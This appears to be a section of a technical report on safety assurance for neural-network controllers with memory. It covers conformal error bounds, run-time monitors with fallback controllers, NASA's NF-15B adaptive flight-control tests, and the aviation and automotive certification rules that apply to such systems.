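In 35 simulated runs on each of three tasks, the controller was always safe with the two-joint arm and with a rope held by two robot arms. When an arm had to carry a cube below a height limit, the controller was safe in 94% of runs. Without the error bounds, it was safe in only 31% of runs with the cube and 69% with the rope, so the bounds clearly help. But 35 runs per task are too few to confirm a small δ. Zero violations in 35 runs is compatible with a violation rate of up to 8%, and the two violations with the cube are compatible with a rate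 of up to 17%.

The guarantee also assumes that scores during operation are exchangeable with the calibration scores, meaning that every ordering of old and new scores is equally likely. Feedback can violate this assumption because the controller's actions determine which states the plant visits. Nath and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and support it by calibrating on varied random runs.

An error bound calibrated under one controller can fail under another, as the one-unit loop shows. If a model of the plant in setting C has the growth factor 0.88 instead of 0.9, its error is 0.02·|x|. We calibrate the bound on the first 20 steps of a run that starts at x = 1 with an empty memory. For δ = 20%, the bound is the 17th smallest error, 0.0056, which corresponds to |x| = 0.28. We then replace the controller with the variant with b = 0.8, which makes x swing between about −1 and 1. The error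 now exceeds the bound in roughly three quarters of all steps instead of at most a fifth. The plant and the model are unchanged, but under the new controller |x| is large more often, and the model's error is larger there.

As a safeguard, Nath and colleagues keep the planned states inside the region that the calibration data cover. This would hardly help here, because both controllers keep |x| below about 1.06 and differ in how often they visit each part of that region. The 20 steps also come from a single run, so they provide less information than 20 independent transitions.

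Treating a whole mission as one trial removes both problems. The engineer freezes the controller, including the error bound it uses, and scores each mission by its largest error. Missions with independently drawn starts and disturbances are exchangeable, however strongly the steps within them depend on each other. For δ = 5%, 19 missions are enough for the conformal guarantee, which is an average over all possible calibration sets. By the formula (1 − ε)ᴺ, 59 missions are needed for 95% confidence in the particular set used. If the measured bound is larger than the controller's, the engineer has to enlarge the controller's bound and repeat the calibration with new missions, because the change makes the controller steer the plant differently.

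## Monitors, fallback controllers and networks that learn during operation

A controller with an uncertain failure rate can still be usable if another controller takes over before a failure does harm. Engineers call this run-time assurance. A monitor checks the loop at every step, a switching rule determines when to reject the network, and a simpler, already trusted fallback controller then replaces it. The safety proof has to cover only these three parts, however badly the network behaves.

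### Switching while recovery is still possible

Let R be a set of safe states that the loop never leaves while the fallback controls it. Run-time assurance is sound if the rule accepts the network's action only when the next state will be in R under every possible disturbance. If the rule rejects the action, the fallback keeps the state in R, so a loop that starts in R always stays safe.

In setting A of the one-unit loop, a suitable fallback applies −1.2·x, limited to between −1 and 1. If it acts without delay, it brings the plant back from every deviation below 5. A monitor that measures only x must allow for the worst action the network could take in the next step, a push of 1 in the wrong direction. It must therefore switch to the fallback at x = 3.33, because 1.2·3.33 + 1 = 5. If the switch takes one step longer, the switching threshold falls to 1.94, and with two extra steps it falls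 to 0.79. Three extra steps leave no usable threshold, because four wrong pushes in a row move the plant from rest to 5.4.

A monitor that also reads the memory can leave the network in control for longer. At x = 4.5, it can accept the network's action if h = 0.9 and reject it if h = −0.9, when the action would push the plant beyond recovery. In a larger network, the hidden state also determines later actions, so the present command can look normal even though the memory has left the range that the stability proof covers. A monitor can check for this, for example by testing whether x and h lie in the ellipse that certifies setting A.

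The designer has to decide what happens to the network's memory after a switch to the fallback. A frozen memory describes the plant as it was before the switch, and an empty one is a poor starting point for a network that takes over a moving plant. The network can instead keep reading the measurements while the fallback acts, but its memory then becomes inaccurate if the update rule assumes that the network's own actions reach the plant. The running sum of a proportional-integral controller, for example, winds up. Feeding the network the actions that the fallback applied helps to avoid this. If a corrupted memory caused the switch, the memory needs a reset or enough time for the corruption to fade. In either case, the network should get control back only when the combined state of plant and memory is inside a certified set. For setting A with an empty memory, the ellipse allows the network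 to resume control up to x = 1.66.

Frequent switching can destabilise a loop even if each controller stabilises it alone. One example is setting A near its target, with the network replaced every few steps by an identical copy whose memory is empty. Each copy's first action is zero because it has not yet received any input. If the network is replaced at every step, the plant never receives a nonzero action and the deviation grows by 20% per step. The deviation grows by 19% between replacements if they are two steps apart, and by 0.3% if they are three steps apart. It shrinks only if each copy stays for at least four steps.

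Switching can also destabilize a plant when the controllers have no memory. Suppose one controller makes a plant with two states follow p⁺ = 2q, q⁺ = 0, and another makes it follow p⁺ = 0, q⁺ = 2p. Each controller alone brings any deviation to zero within two steps. If they alternate, the deviation grows from q = 1 to p = 2, then q = 4, then p = 8. The usual remedy is a minimum time between switches, which here is two steps. A sound switching rule keeps the state in R however often it switches, but it does not ensure that the plant settles.

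### Weights as a state

A network that learns during operation has a state even if it has no recurrent connections. Its weights depend on past inputs and affect later outputs, just as a hidden state does. Suppose the plant of setting A has a controller with a single weight W:

x⁺ = 1.2·x − W·x + d,  W⁺ = W + g·x²

The weight W grows, strengthening the controller, until the deviation is gone. A constant disturbance d = 0.1 keeps the deviation from ever reaching zero, so W keeps growing. With g = 0.1 and W starting at 1.2, the deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.05 over about 2,300 steps while W climbs to 2.2, and the learning seems to work well. Above 2.2, each correction leaves a larger deviation in the opposite direction, and the loop diverges.

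Three remedies are common. A dead zone stops learning while the error is small. If W changes only when |x| exceeds 0.08, W stops growing at about 1.45. A leak pulls the weight back toward zero. With the update W⁺ = W + g·(x² − 0.05·|x|·W), W settles at about 1.52. The third remedy is a fixed limit on the weight. NASA used all three on a fighter aircraft.

### The F-15 programme: identifying the aircraft

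The Intelligent Flight Control System project flew neural networks on an NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 with canards, which are small extra wings ahead of the main ones. Pilots' commands reached the control surfaces only through computers. The project aimed to keep an aircraft flyable after damage or a jammed control surface, which a fixed control law may not tolerate.

The first generation estimated how the aircraft responds and passed the result to a conventional optimal controller. A pre-trained network with fixed weights supplied the aerodynamic derivatives, which describe how strongly forces and moments change with the aircraft's angles and control surfaces. NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) reports that the network flew 15 times in spring 1999 and provided "correct online stability data". FlightGlobal quotes NASA as saying that the aircraft overshot a little in pitch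 and that some pilots found it "a bit sloppy".

Williams-Hayes (2004) reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the data were wrong. The network had learned the aerodynamics of the aircraft with square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. The team noticed only after the flights, and then left the mistake in place to test whether the learning part could find it.

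In that part, an algorithm estimated the derivatives during flight and marked each estimate as valid or invalid. A second network, which could add nodes as it learned, then stored the valid corrections by flight condition. The team cut the number of estimated derivatives from 26 to 13 because pilots move several surfaces together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A safety monitor compared sums of the derivatives with known limits and switched the system off after one large error or a persistent smaller one.

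In the summer 2003 flights, the aircraft recorded the corrections but did not pass them to the controller. Two automated manoeuvres gave nearly the same correction for the effect of angle of attack on pitching moment, 0.0025 and 0.0024, which was more than half the original value. Corrections for the vertical force agreed less well, at 0.0017 and 0.0030 for angle of attack. With the corrections added, the simulator matched the flight data better and predicted better handling. Williams-Hayes shows that the system could detect its own error, but these flights did not test how the loop behaves when the controller uses what the network has learned.

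### The second generation: learning from the error

The second generation did not identify the aircraft at all. A reference model translated the pilot's stick movements into the desired rotation, and a simplified aerodynamic model calculated the surface commands to achieve it. A network then added a correction WᵀB, where B lists sensor readings, commands and a constant. The weights followed

dW/dt = −G·(Z·B + L·|Z|·W)

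where Z measures the error between the aircraft and the reference model, G sets the learning speed and L is a leak. The weights changed 80 times a second, within fixed limits. The dead zones were 20% larger than the errors that moderately aggressive manoeuvres had produced in simulation.

It is unclear how much was proved about this law. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) cites a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. The slides *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) say that the project's attempt to use Lyapunov methods for verification "was not conclusive". Both statements can be true if the proof covers an idealised version of the law, but neither document explains the difference. The project therefore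 did not rely on a proof.

### Limiting what the network can do

The learning network ran on a single research processor, while the flight control computers had four redundant channels. The team assumed that the processor could fail at any moment and command a hardover, a sudden and lasting movement of a control surface, so it had to show that the aircraft could survive the worst command. The pilots accepted at most 2 g of vertical and 0.5 g of sideways acceleration beyond trimmed flight when the network disengaged, and the structure had to stay below 80% of its design limit load.

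The first monitor compared angles, rates, accelerations and other quantities with fixed limits and reverted to the conventional control laws if any of them exceeded its limit. It failed the soundness condition. In a simulated pitch hardover, it disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the response was unacceptable, but the monitor never disengaged the network because the sideways acceleration stayed below the limit.

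The team then monitored the network's command instead of the aircraft's response. The new monitor, the floating limiter, places a window around the command and moves it slowly to follow the command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. A command that keeps moving in one direction soon meets the edge and can then move only as fast as the edge does. At that point learning stops and a timer starts. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional laws take over through a one-second fade. In the same pitch hardover, the peak with this monitor was about 2.3 g.

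A tight window would also block the large corrections that a damaged aircraft needs. The limiter therefore used a nearly stationary window before a failure, a faster one for three seconds after it, and another setting after that. The settings depended on the type and size of the failure, which the pilot had selected in the cockpit. Nobody would know the type and size of real damage in advance, so the limiter would need one set of settings that suits every failure.

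To check structural loads, Larson and colleagues simulated demanding manoeuvres repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In level flight with one simulated failure, a hardover without the limiter produced 11 g and loaded the forward fuselage to more than 200% of its design limit. With the limiter, the peak was about 2.5 g and the load stayed well below 80%. In a few cases the limiter was too strict and disengaged the network almost at once. Burken and Larson report that the limiter disengaged the network 14 times in all.

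The rest of the verification was mostly ordinary software testing. The team generated code automatically from block diagrams and ran the same check case on the diagram, on the code on a desktop computer, and on the flight hardware connected to a simulator. The hardware results could not match the others exactly because the aircraft's data bus carries 16 bits per signal instead of 64. Each written requirement had its own test, which both a test conductor and a witness marked as pass or fail. The team fixed some faults by changing settings in a configuration file and left minor ones with a work-around. Such tests can show that the code implements the learning law, but not which weights the law will reach.

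### Flying with a jammed surface

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes flights in which software froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick back then produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots each flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how well they could hold position on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Both gave a rating of 2 when the stabilator was working normally.

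| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° below trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° below trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° below trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° below trim | B | 3 | 4 in both |

Adaptation brought no consistent improvement. Pilot A found the aircraft more responsive in the second case, and the flight data support this, with about 30% less unwanted roll. But Pilot B twice had a roll oscillation in which his own corrections kept the aircraft swinging. Pilots also adapt, and Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 on a later flight with the same failure. With two pilots and few flights, a difference of one point means little, but the oscillations clearly explain the two ratings of 7.

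Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation by freezing the recorded weights in a linear model of the aircraft. One weight, which fed roll motion into the pitch command, reduced the unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. Changing a second weight from −0.15 to −0.5 would have restored the roll response with no apparent drawback. The network did not learn this value because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have let it learn, but might also have made it react to every small error.

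The aircraft responds to small movements in practically the same way at all three frozen positions, yet the oscillation occurred in only two of Pilot B's three flights with adaptation. The weights had taken different values in each flight. As with a hidden state, testing the failure once therefore does not show how the aircraft will behave the next time.

### Flying with reduced stability

In a second experiment, the canards reacted to the angle of attack in a way that made the aircraft less stable. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured how much gain the pitch loop could lose before becoming unstable. The canard setting in the table multiplies the canards' normal reaction, and the percentages are converted from his decibel values.

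| Canard setting | Tolerated loss, no adaptation | Tolerated loss, with adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12° | not flown |

This is the best evidence in the programme that adaptation helps, and the benefit grows with the severity of the failure. But the margin calculation assumes a loop that does not change, so Bosworth fixed the weights at their average over the final test manoeuvre, although they kept changing in flight. At the setting −1.5, a second run of the same manoeuvre changed them further and raised the loop gain again. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but the margin against too much gain shrank, and a further rise in gain could eventually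 excite airframe vibrations.

The learning law reduces the tracking error and contains no measure of stability, so it responds only once the aircraft oscillates. The one-weight example above fails in the same way, with its error shrinking just before the loop becomes unstable. Bosworth suggests including the stability margin in the learning law. Burken, Hanson and colleagues tested improved versions of the network in later flights, reported in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

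### A running estimate of risk

Researchers have also used data from an F-15 simulator to develop a risk estimate for learning networks. During operation, several monitors check whether the learning is settling, using measures that should fall from step to step, like a Lyapunov function. Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence, or a set of fuzzy rules then merges their outputs into one measure of confidence. In the simplest case, one monitor gives 80% support to the network behaving well and 20% to the opposite, and another gives 60% and 40%. Under Dempster–Shafer theory, the combined support for the network behaving well is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or 86%.

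This figure is higher than either input because the basic rule treats the monitors as independent sources of evidence, but monitors of the same network may be wrong at the same time. The evidence for the method is heuristic, and a high confidence does not establish that the fallback controller can still recover. The method could warn a pilot early, but a switching rule also needs the condition on R.

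### Replacing the controller on a stability budget

Another way to adapt is to replace the whole controller from time to time. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) proves that the loop stays stable if each replacement meets a condition on gains. The plant must be stable, either on its own or with a base controller. As in the Youla construction, a model of the plant reconstructs the disturbances and the network reacts to them. Each new network starts with an empty memory, but its first input is the current state of the plant, so it can act immediately, unlike the copies in the switching example.

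Let γ₁ be the gain of the plant and γ₂ that of the new network, and let s be the size of the plant's state at the moment of replacement. For the plant, the replacement is a fresh start with an initial shock of size s. Until the next replacement,

‖u‖ ≤ γ₂·(s + ‖w‖)  and  ‖x‖ ≤ γ₁·(s + ‖u‖ + ‖w‖)

where w is the disturbance in that period. Together these give

‖x‖ ≤ γ₁·(γ₂ + 1)·(s + ‖w‖)

The designer sets a budget r for each replacement and permits it only if

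γ₁·(γ₂ + 1)·s ≤ r

If the budgets have a finite total size, measured with the same norm as the signals, the shocks cannot add up to an infinite response. The loop then remains stable after any number of replacements, with no minimum time required between them, provided that all the networks stay within a common gain limit and the disturbance also has finite size.

The condition can be applied in two ways. In the time-scheduled scheme, the controller attempts an update at fixed intervals, measures the state's size s and computes the largest permitted gain, r/(γ₁·s) − 1. With γ₁ = 2 and r = 1, a state of size 0.1 allows a gain of up to 4. At a size of 0.5, no positive gain is permitted, and the controller keeps the old network. In the state-triggered scheme, the designer fixes the gain limit and the controller waits to update until the state is small enough. With the same γ₁ and r, a gain limit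 of 4 gives a threshold of 0.1.

If the budget halves with each update, the next thresholds are 0.05 and 0.025. Persistent gusts that keep the state near 0.03 would block the update at 0.025 and every later one. The budget can remain constant if signals are measured by their largest value instead of their total size, but then the basic theorem guarantees only that the state stays bounded.

Stability follows from the gains, so training between updates can stop early without endangering it. Saccani and colleagues tested recurrent equilibrium networks with a prescribed gain in two simulated tasks, with 50 runs each. In the first, two robots had to pass through a narrow valley. The controller attempted an update every two time steps, and the average cost was 35.1% lower than with a network trained only in advance. With sudden shocks that the training had not included, it was 40.3% lower. In the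 second task, a robot followed a circle between moving obstacles. Updating at every step gave a lower and less variable cost than either the fixed network or a planner that recomputed a sequence of actions at each step.

Neither task included a controller that switched without the gain condition, so the experiments show the benefit of updating but not how often the condition prevents instability. The second task allowed up to 100 rounds of gradient descent per update, which a real robot would have to complete within a 0.05-second time step.

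Learning can also be confined to a part of the network that cannot affect its memory. Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, update only the output layer of a recurrent plant model. A predictive controller steers the plant to produce informative data until further learning would hardly improve control performance. The method keeps the output within its limits with a chosen high probability, but assumes the rest of the network already describes the plant correctly. It performed well on a simulated district heating system.

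### What the two approaches guarantee

| | F-15, second generation | Saccani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to | a changed aircraft | changed goals and disturbances |
| Adapts when | the error is large | the plant's state is small |
| Restricts | the network's commands | the gain and timing of each new network |
| If the check fails | conventional control laws take over | the old network stays in charge |
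| Main claim | a hardover stays within acceleration and load limits | the loop is stable after any number of updates |
| Basis | simulated hardovers | a theorem that assumes an exact plant model |

The F-15 limiter protects the aircraft from a sudden wrong command, even one caused by a broken processor, which the theorem of Saccani and colleagues does not consider. But the limiter does not guarantee that learning improves control or even keeps the loop stable, and Pilot B's oscillation built up with the network still engaged.

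The theorem rules out instability, but it does not usefully limit the size of a single excursion. With γ₁ = 2 and a gain limit of 4, a disturbance of size 0.5 may add up to 5 to the size of the state. A loop that has to stay within a limit of 2 g would still need a monitor.

Damage to the aircraft is the hardest case for both. It changes the plant, so the model and γ₁ are no longer correct, and Saccani and colleagues leave such errors to future work. Damage also moves the state far from its target, which blocks updates when a new controller is most needed. The F-15 network could adapt then, but its safety depended on conventional control laws that might not be able to fly the damaged aircraft.

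## What certification rules require of models with memory

A Lyapunov function is a mathematical certificate that anyone can check, and it proves a claim about every run of a set of equations. Certification is a public authority's decision that a whole product, such as an aircraft with its sensors, computers and manuals, meets the rules. The ellipse for setting A of the one-unit loop proves that the loop returns to its target from certain starts. An authority will also want to know whether the real plant grows by 20% per step, whether the onboard computer runs the update that the proof describes, and whether returning to that target is safe.

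In a paper for other aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists questions to ask an applicant about the system's purpose and limits, its risks, the training data, the role of the human, monitoring after deployment and the access the authority needs. A stability proof helps answer only one or two of these questions.

### Why tracing code to requirements fails

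The main standard for ordinary airborne software is DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). Under it, developers write down what the software must do, break this into smaller requirements and link the source code to them. Testers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because untested code may do something the requirements don't call for.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this approach fails. A network's behaviour comes from data, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, also notes that systems with AI lack traceability of design intent.

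Code coverage is weak evidence of dependability here, as the controller in setting C shows. The controller is one line of code, h⁺ = tanh(0.5·h + 0.2·x), and one test covers it. Changing 0.2 to 0.8 alters no code and leaves coverage at 100%, but it makes the loop oscillate forever.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's alternative is learning assurance, in which developers have to show that they found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) sets this out as guidance, which is not yet a rule.

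The work follows a W-shaped process. Conventional development has the shape of a V, with requirements on the way down and verification on the way up, and the W adds a second V for learning. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean:

1. Derive the model's requirements from those of the system.
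2. Collect, label and divide the data for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the metrics, the candidate architectures and the training software.
4. Train the candidates and select the best one on the validation data.
5. Evaluate that one model on the test data and study its failures.
6. Convert it for the onboard computer.
7. Verify the converted model's speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. Check independently that the data were suitable and correctly used, then verify the system's requirements.

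Cima and colleagues call it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after the conversion in step 6. This is harder to ensure for a model with memory, because rounding errors feed back into the next step. Suppose a memory entry keeps 99% of its value per step and the onboard computer stores it in 8 bits, as one of 256 values between −1 and 1. In training, the entry decays from 1 to 0.01 in about 460 steps. Onboard, it gets stuck near 0.39, because 1% of 0.39 is less than half the spacing between stored values, so rounding restores the old value every time. The error in any single step is at most 0.004, so a test that checks steps individually would probably not detect that the entry has stopped decaying.

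EASA also requires an operational design domain, a description of the conditions under which the model has to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) develops a procedure for writing one and applies it to a collision avoidance system, producing a more detailed domain than earlier attempts. For a controller with memory, a domain that lists only physical conditions is incomplete. In setting A, whether the loop recovers from x = 3.6 depends on the starting memory, so the domain also has to specify either the starting memory or the input histories that can precede each state.

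Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the objectives for performance and robustness. Applicants have to test the model on independent data that reflect its operating conditions, give quantified bounds on how well it generalises, and show that the conversion did not degrade it. Robustness includes resilience to noise and small input changes, and acceptable behaviour in abnormal situations. None of these objectives requires evidence that a control loop returns to its target. That has to be a system requirement in step 1 of the W, and the engineer then needs the closed-loop methods from earlier sections to check it.

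The bounds on generalisation are also a problem for recurrent networks. Cima and colleagues define supervised learning as approximating a function f from pairs of an input x and its correct output f(x). For a recurrent network, x must be the whole input history, so a recorded flight counts as roughly one independent example, just as a mission counts as one trial.

EASA also asks for data recording, partly so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. They can recompute a memoryless controller's action from the last measurement, and that of the controller in setting C almost exactly from the last 20. If the effect of old inputs on a network fades slowly or not at all, the recorder must store the hidden state or every input since the last reset.

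### Recurrent networks and learning in operation

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its proposed rules do not permit continuous or online learning in certified environments. Models must learn offline, and new versions must go through a controlled change process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) likewise distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and will begin with models that stay fixed after deployment. A network like the one on NASA's F-15, whose weights changed in flight, would therefore not qualify.

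Neither the scope section of Issue 02 nor the scope slides for the planned industry standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), name recurrent networks. Issue 02 sorts methods by how they learn. It treats supervised learning in depth, sets first objectives for unsupervised learning and defers reinforcement learning. The slides restrict the standard's first issue to "non-adaptive" models trained offline by supervised learning. They do not specify how that term applies to a network like RAPTOR, whose weights never change but whose hidden state adapts to each drone. An applicant would have to settle this with the authority.

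The training method may be a bigger obstacle to certification than the memory. A recurrent plant model or virtual sensor can be trained by supervised learning, using recorded data with known answers. Gu and colleagues trained their controllers using rewards in trial runs, which EASA classes as reinforcement learning.

A component's criticality can also prevent certification. In aviation, each component has an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept no supervised learning at levels A or B, and will accept unsupervised learning only at level D. The draft industry standard also stops at level C. A network that directly controls an airliner's control surfaces would normally belong at level A or B, so neither scheme covers it, even if it has a strong stability proof.

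EASA also prohibits lowering the assurance level of items inside a machine learning component. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that the requirements on the network are not reduced because it is part of a larger system. Adding a monitor and a fallback controller may therefore not reduce the evidence needed for the network itself.

### Which of these rules exist yet

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation (Bailey,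 *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). As of September 2026, EASA had not published the second proposal or answered the comments on the first (AVweb, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

ED-324/ARP6983 has not been published either. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

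| Document | Status in October 2026 | Learning methods |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | guidance since March 2024 | supervised, first objectives for unsupervised |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | comment period ended in August | adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| NPA 2025-07 | proposal, replies to comments pending | supervised and unsupervised |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | draft | supervised, offline |

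Proposed Issue 03 is the most relevant of these for controllers trained in simulation. EASA (2026) says the issue also explores "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise remotely or not at all. The industry standard will follow more slowly, since EUROCAE plans a report on the gaps concerning reinforcement learning for June 2027.

The FAA works from individual applications instead of general rules. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D and the pilot makes the decision, so the agreement offers little guidance on a network in a fast control loop.

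The FAA also objects that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. It wants evidence about the model itself, including its expected error and its sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes). A certified Lipschitz bound is evidence of sensitivity. The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That may be adequate for a classifier, but Doyle's example shows that a controller can perform optimally on its model and still become unstable when the actuator is 2% too strong.

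### Road vehicles and general standards

For cars, the functional safety standard ISO 26262 has the same difficulty as DO-178C, because it assumes that programmers specify the behaviour. A second standard, ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), deals with systems that cause harm although nothing in them is broken. Bacciu, Carta and colleagues (2021) combine the two in *Towards Functional Safety Compliance of Recurrent Neural Networks*, one of the few proposals written specifically for networks with memory. It has three steps:

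1. Measure how much noise an input sequence can contain before the network's accuracy falls below, for example, 95%, 80% and 50%.
2. Choose safety measures to match. A robust network may need one simple redundant system to check its output, and a fragile one needs several. If the comparison cannot settle a disagreement, the vehicle goes to a safe state.
3. Test the whole system in known and unknown hazardous scenarios, counting dangerous events against limits set in advance.

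They tried only the first step, with POPQORN, on networks that recognise stress from body sensors. The robustness values are the amounts of noise needed to change the answer, over 50 samples:

| Hidden units | Accuracy | Mean robustness | Lowest robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 83% | 0.0890 | 0.0014 |
| 128 | 86% | 0.0022 | 0.0008 |
| 256 | 89% | 0.0353 | 0.0031 |

Bacciu and colleagues note that the network with the highest mean robustness is the least accurate. But for safety, the lowest robustness matters more than the mean, and by that measure the largest network is both the most robust and the most accurate. Their method averages over samples, which would hide this result. They call the proposal work in progress, and they test it on a stress detector rather than in a control loop.

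For models with memory, the comparison in step 2 also requires that differences between the two memories shrink. Suppose the redundant system is a copy of the controller that reads the same measurements. In setting C, any difference between the two memories at least halves at each step, so a lasting disagreement indicates a fault. In setting B, a difference of one millionth grows by about 10% per step near the target and reaches 0.1 after about 120 steps. The copy then settles near 0.50 or −0.50 while the active controller rests at zero, and the comparison falsely indicates a fault. Contraction is therefore useful for this comparison, even though the loop in setting B is stable without it.

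ISO has since published a specification for AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It covers the life cycle of AI components, from safety requirements and data to the evidence for an assurance argument. ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, which applies across industries, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

Engineers should check what "stability" means in these standards. A draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines it as the ability to produce the same output when the input changes in specified ways. A controller whose output is always zero meets this definition but cannot stabilise the plant in setting A.

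### An assurance argument for a recurrent controller

An assurance argument divides a safety claim into sub-claims until there is evidence for each. One such safety claim, for setting C, is that |x| stays below 0.5 in every mission that starts with |x| at most 0.1.

| Sub-claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Staying below 0.5 prevents harm | hazard analysis of the whole product |
| Pushes that the model leaves out never exceed 0.034 per step | measurements, physical limits, operating records |
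| With such pushes, the modelled loop stays below 0.5 forever | invariant set |
| The onboard computer runs the modelled update in time | rounding analysis, comparison of long runs, timing tests |
| The memory starts empty, and the system detects corruption | code review, fault injection |
| The fallback takes over in time if the network fails | proof of the switching rule, simulated hardovers |
| The weights in service are the ones assessed | configuration control |

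The figure of 0.034 comes from the Lyapunov function V used earlier to find the invariant set for pushes of 0.01. Since |x| is below 0.5 wherever √V is below 0.46, and √V shrinks by at least 7.5% per step, the pushes can be as large as 0.075·0.46, or about 0.034. Model error also acts as a push. If the plant's growth factor is 0.92 instead of 0.90, the difference is equivalent to a push of up to 0.01 at |x| = 0.5.

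The second sub-claim is the weakest because only finite data support the limit on the pushes, whereas the invariant set is certain within its assumptions. If 3,000 recorded missions contain no push above 0.034, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most one mission in 1,000 will contain one. Even with a rigorous proof, the argument as a whole supports no stronger claim than this unless there is further evidence, such as a physical limit on the pushes.

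An error in the plant model can also weaken the sub-claim about the fallback, because the proof of the switching rule usually relies on the same model. An authority should therefore not count the invariant set and the fallback as two independent protections. Using a separate model for the fallback, or testing the fallback on the real plant, would reduce this dependence.

The engineer can keep checking the second sub-claim in service, where EASA already expects continuous monitoring. If the sensor is accurate, the push at each step is the measured deviation minus the predicted deviation, 0.9·x − h. A push above 0.034 would show that the proof's assumptions no longer hold. The warning comes one step late, so the fallback still needs enough room to recover.
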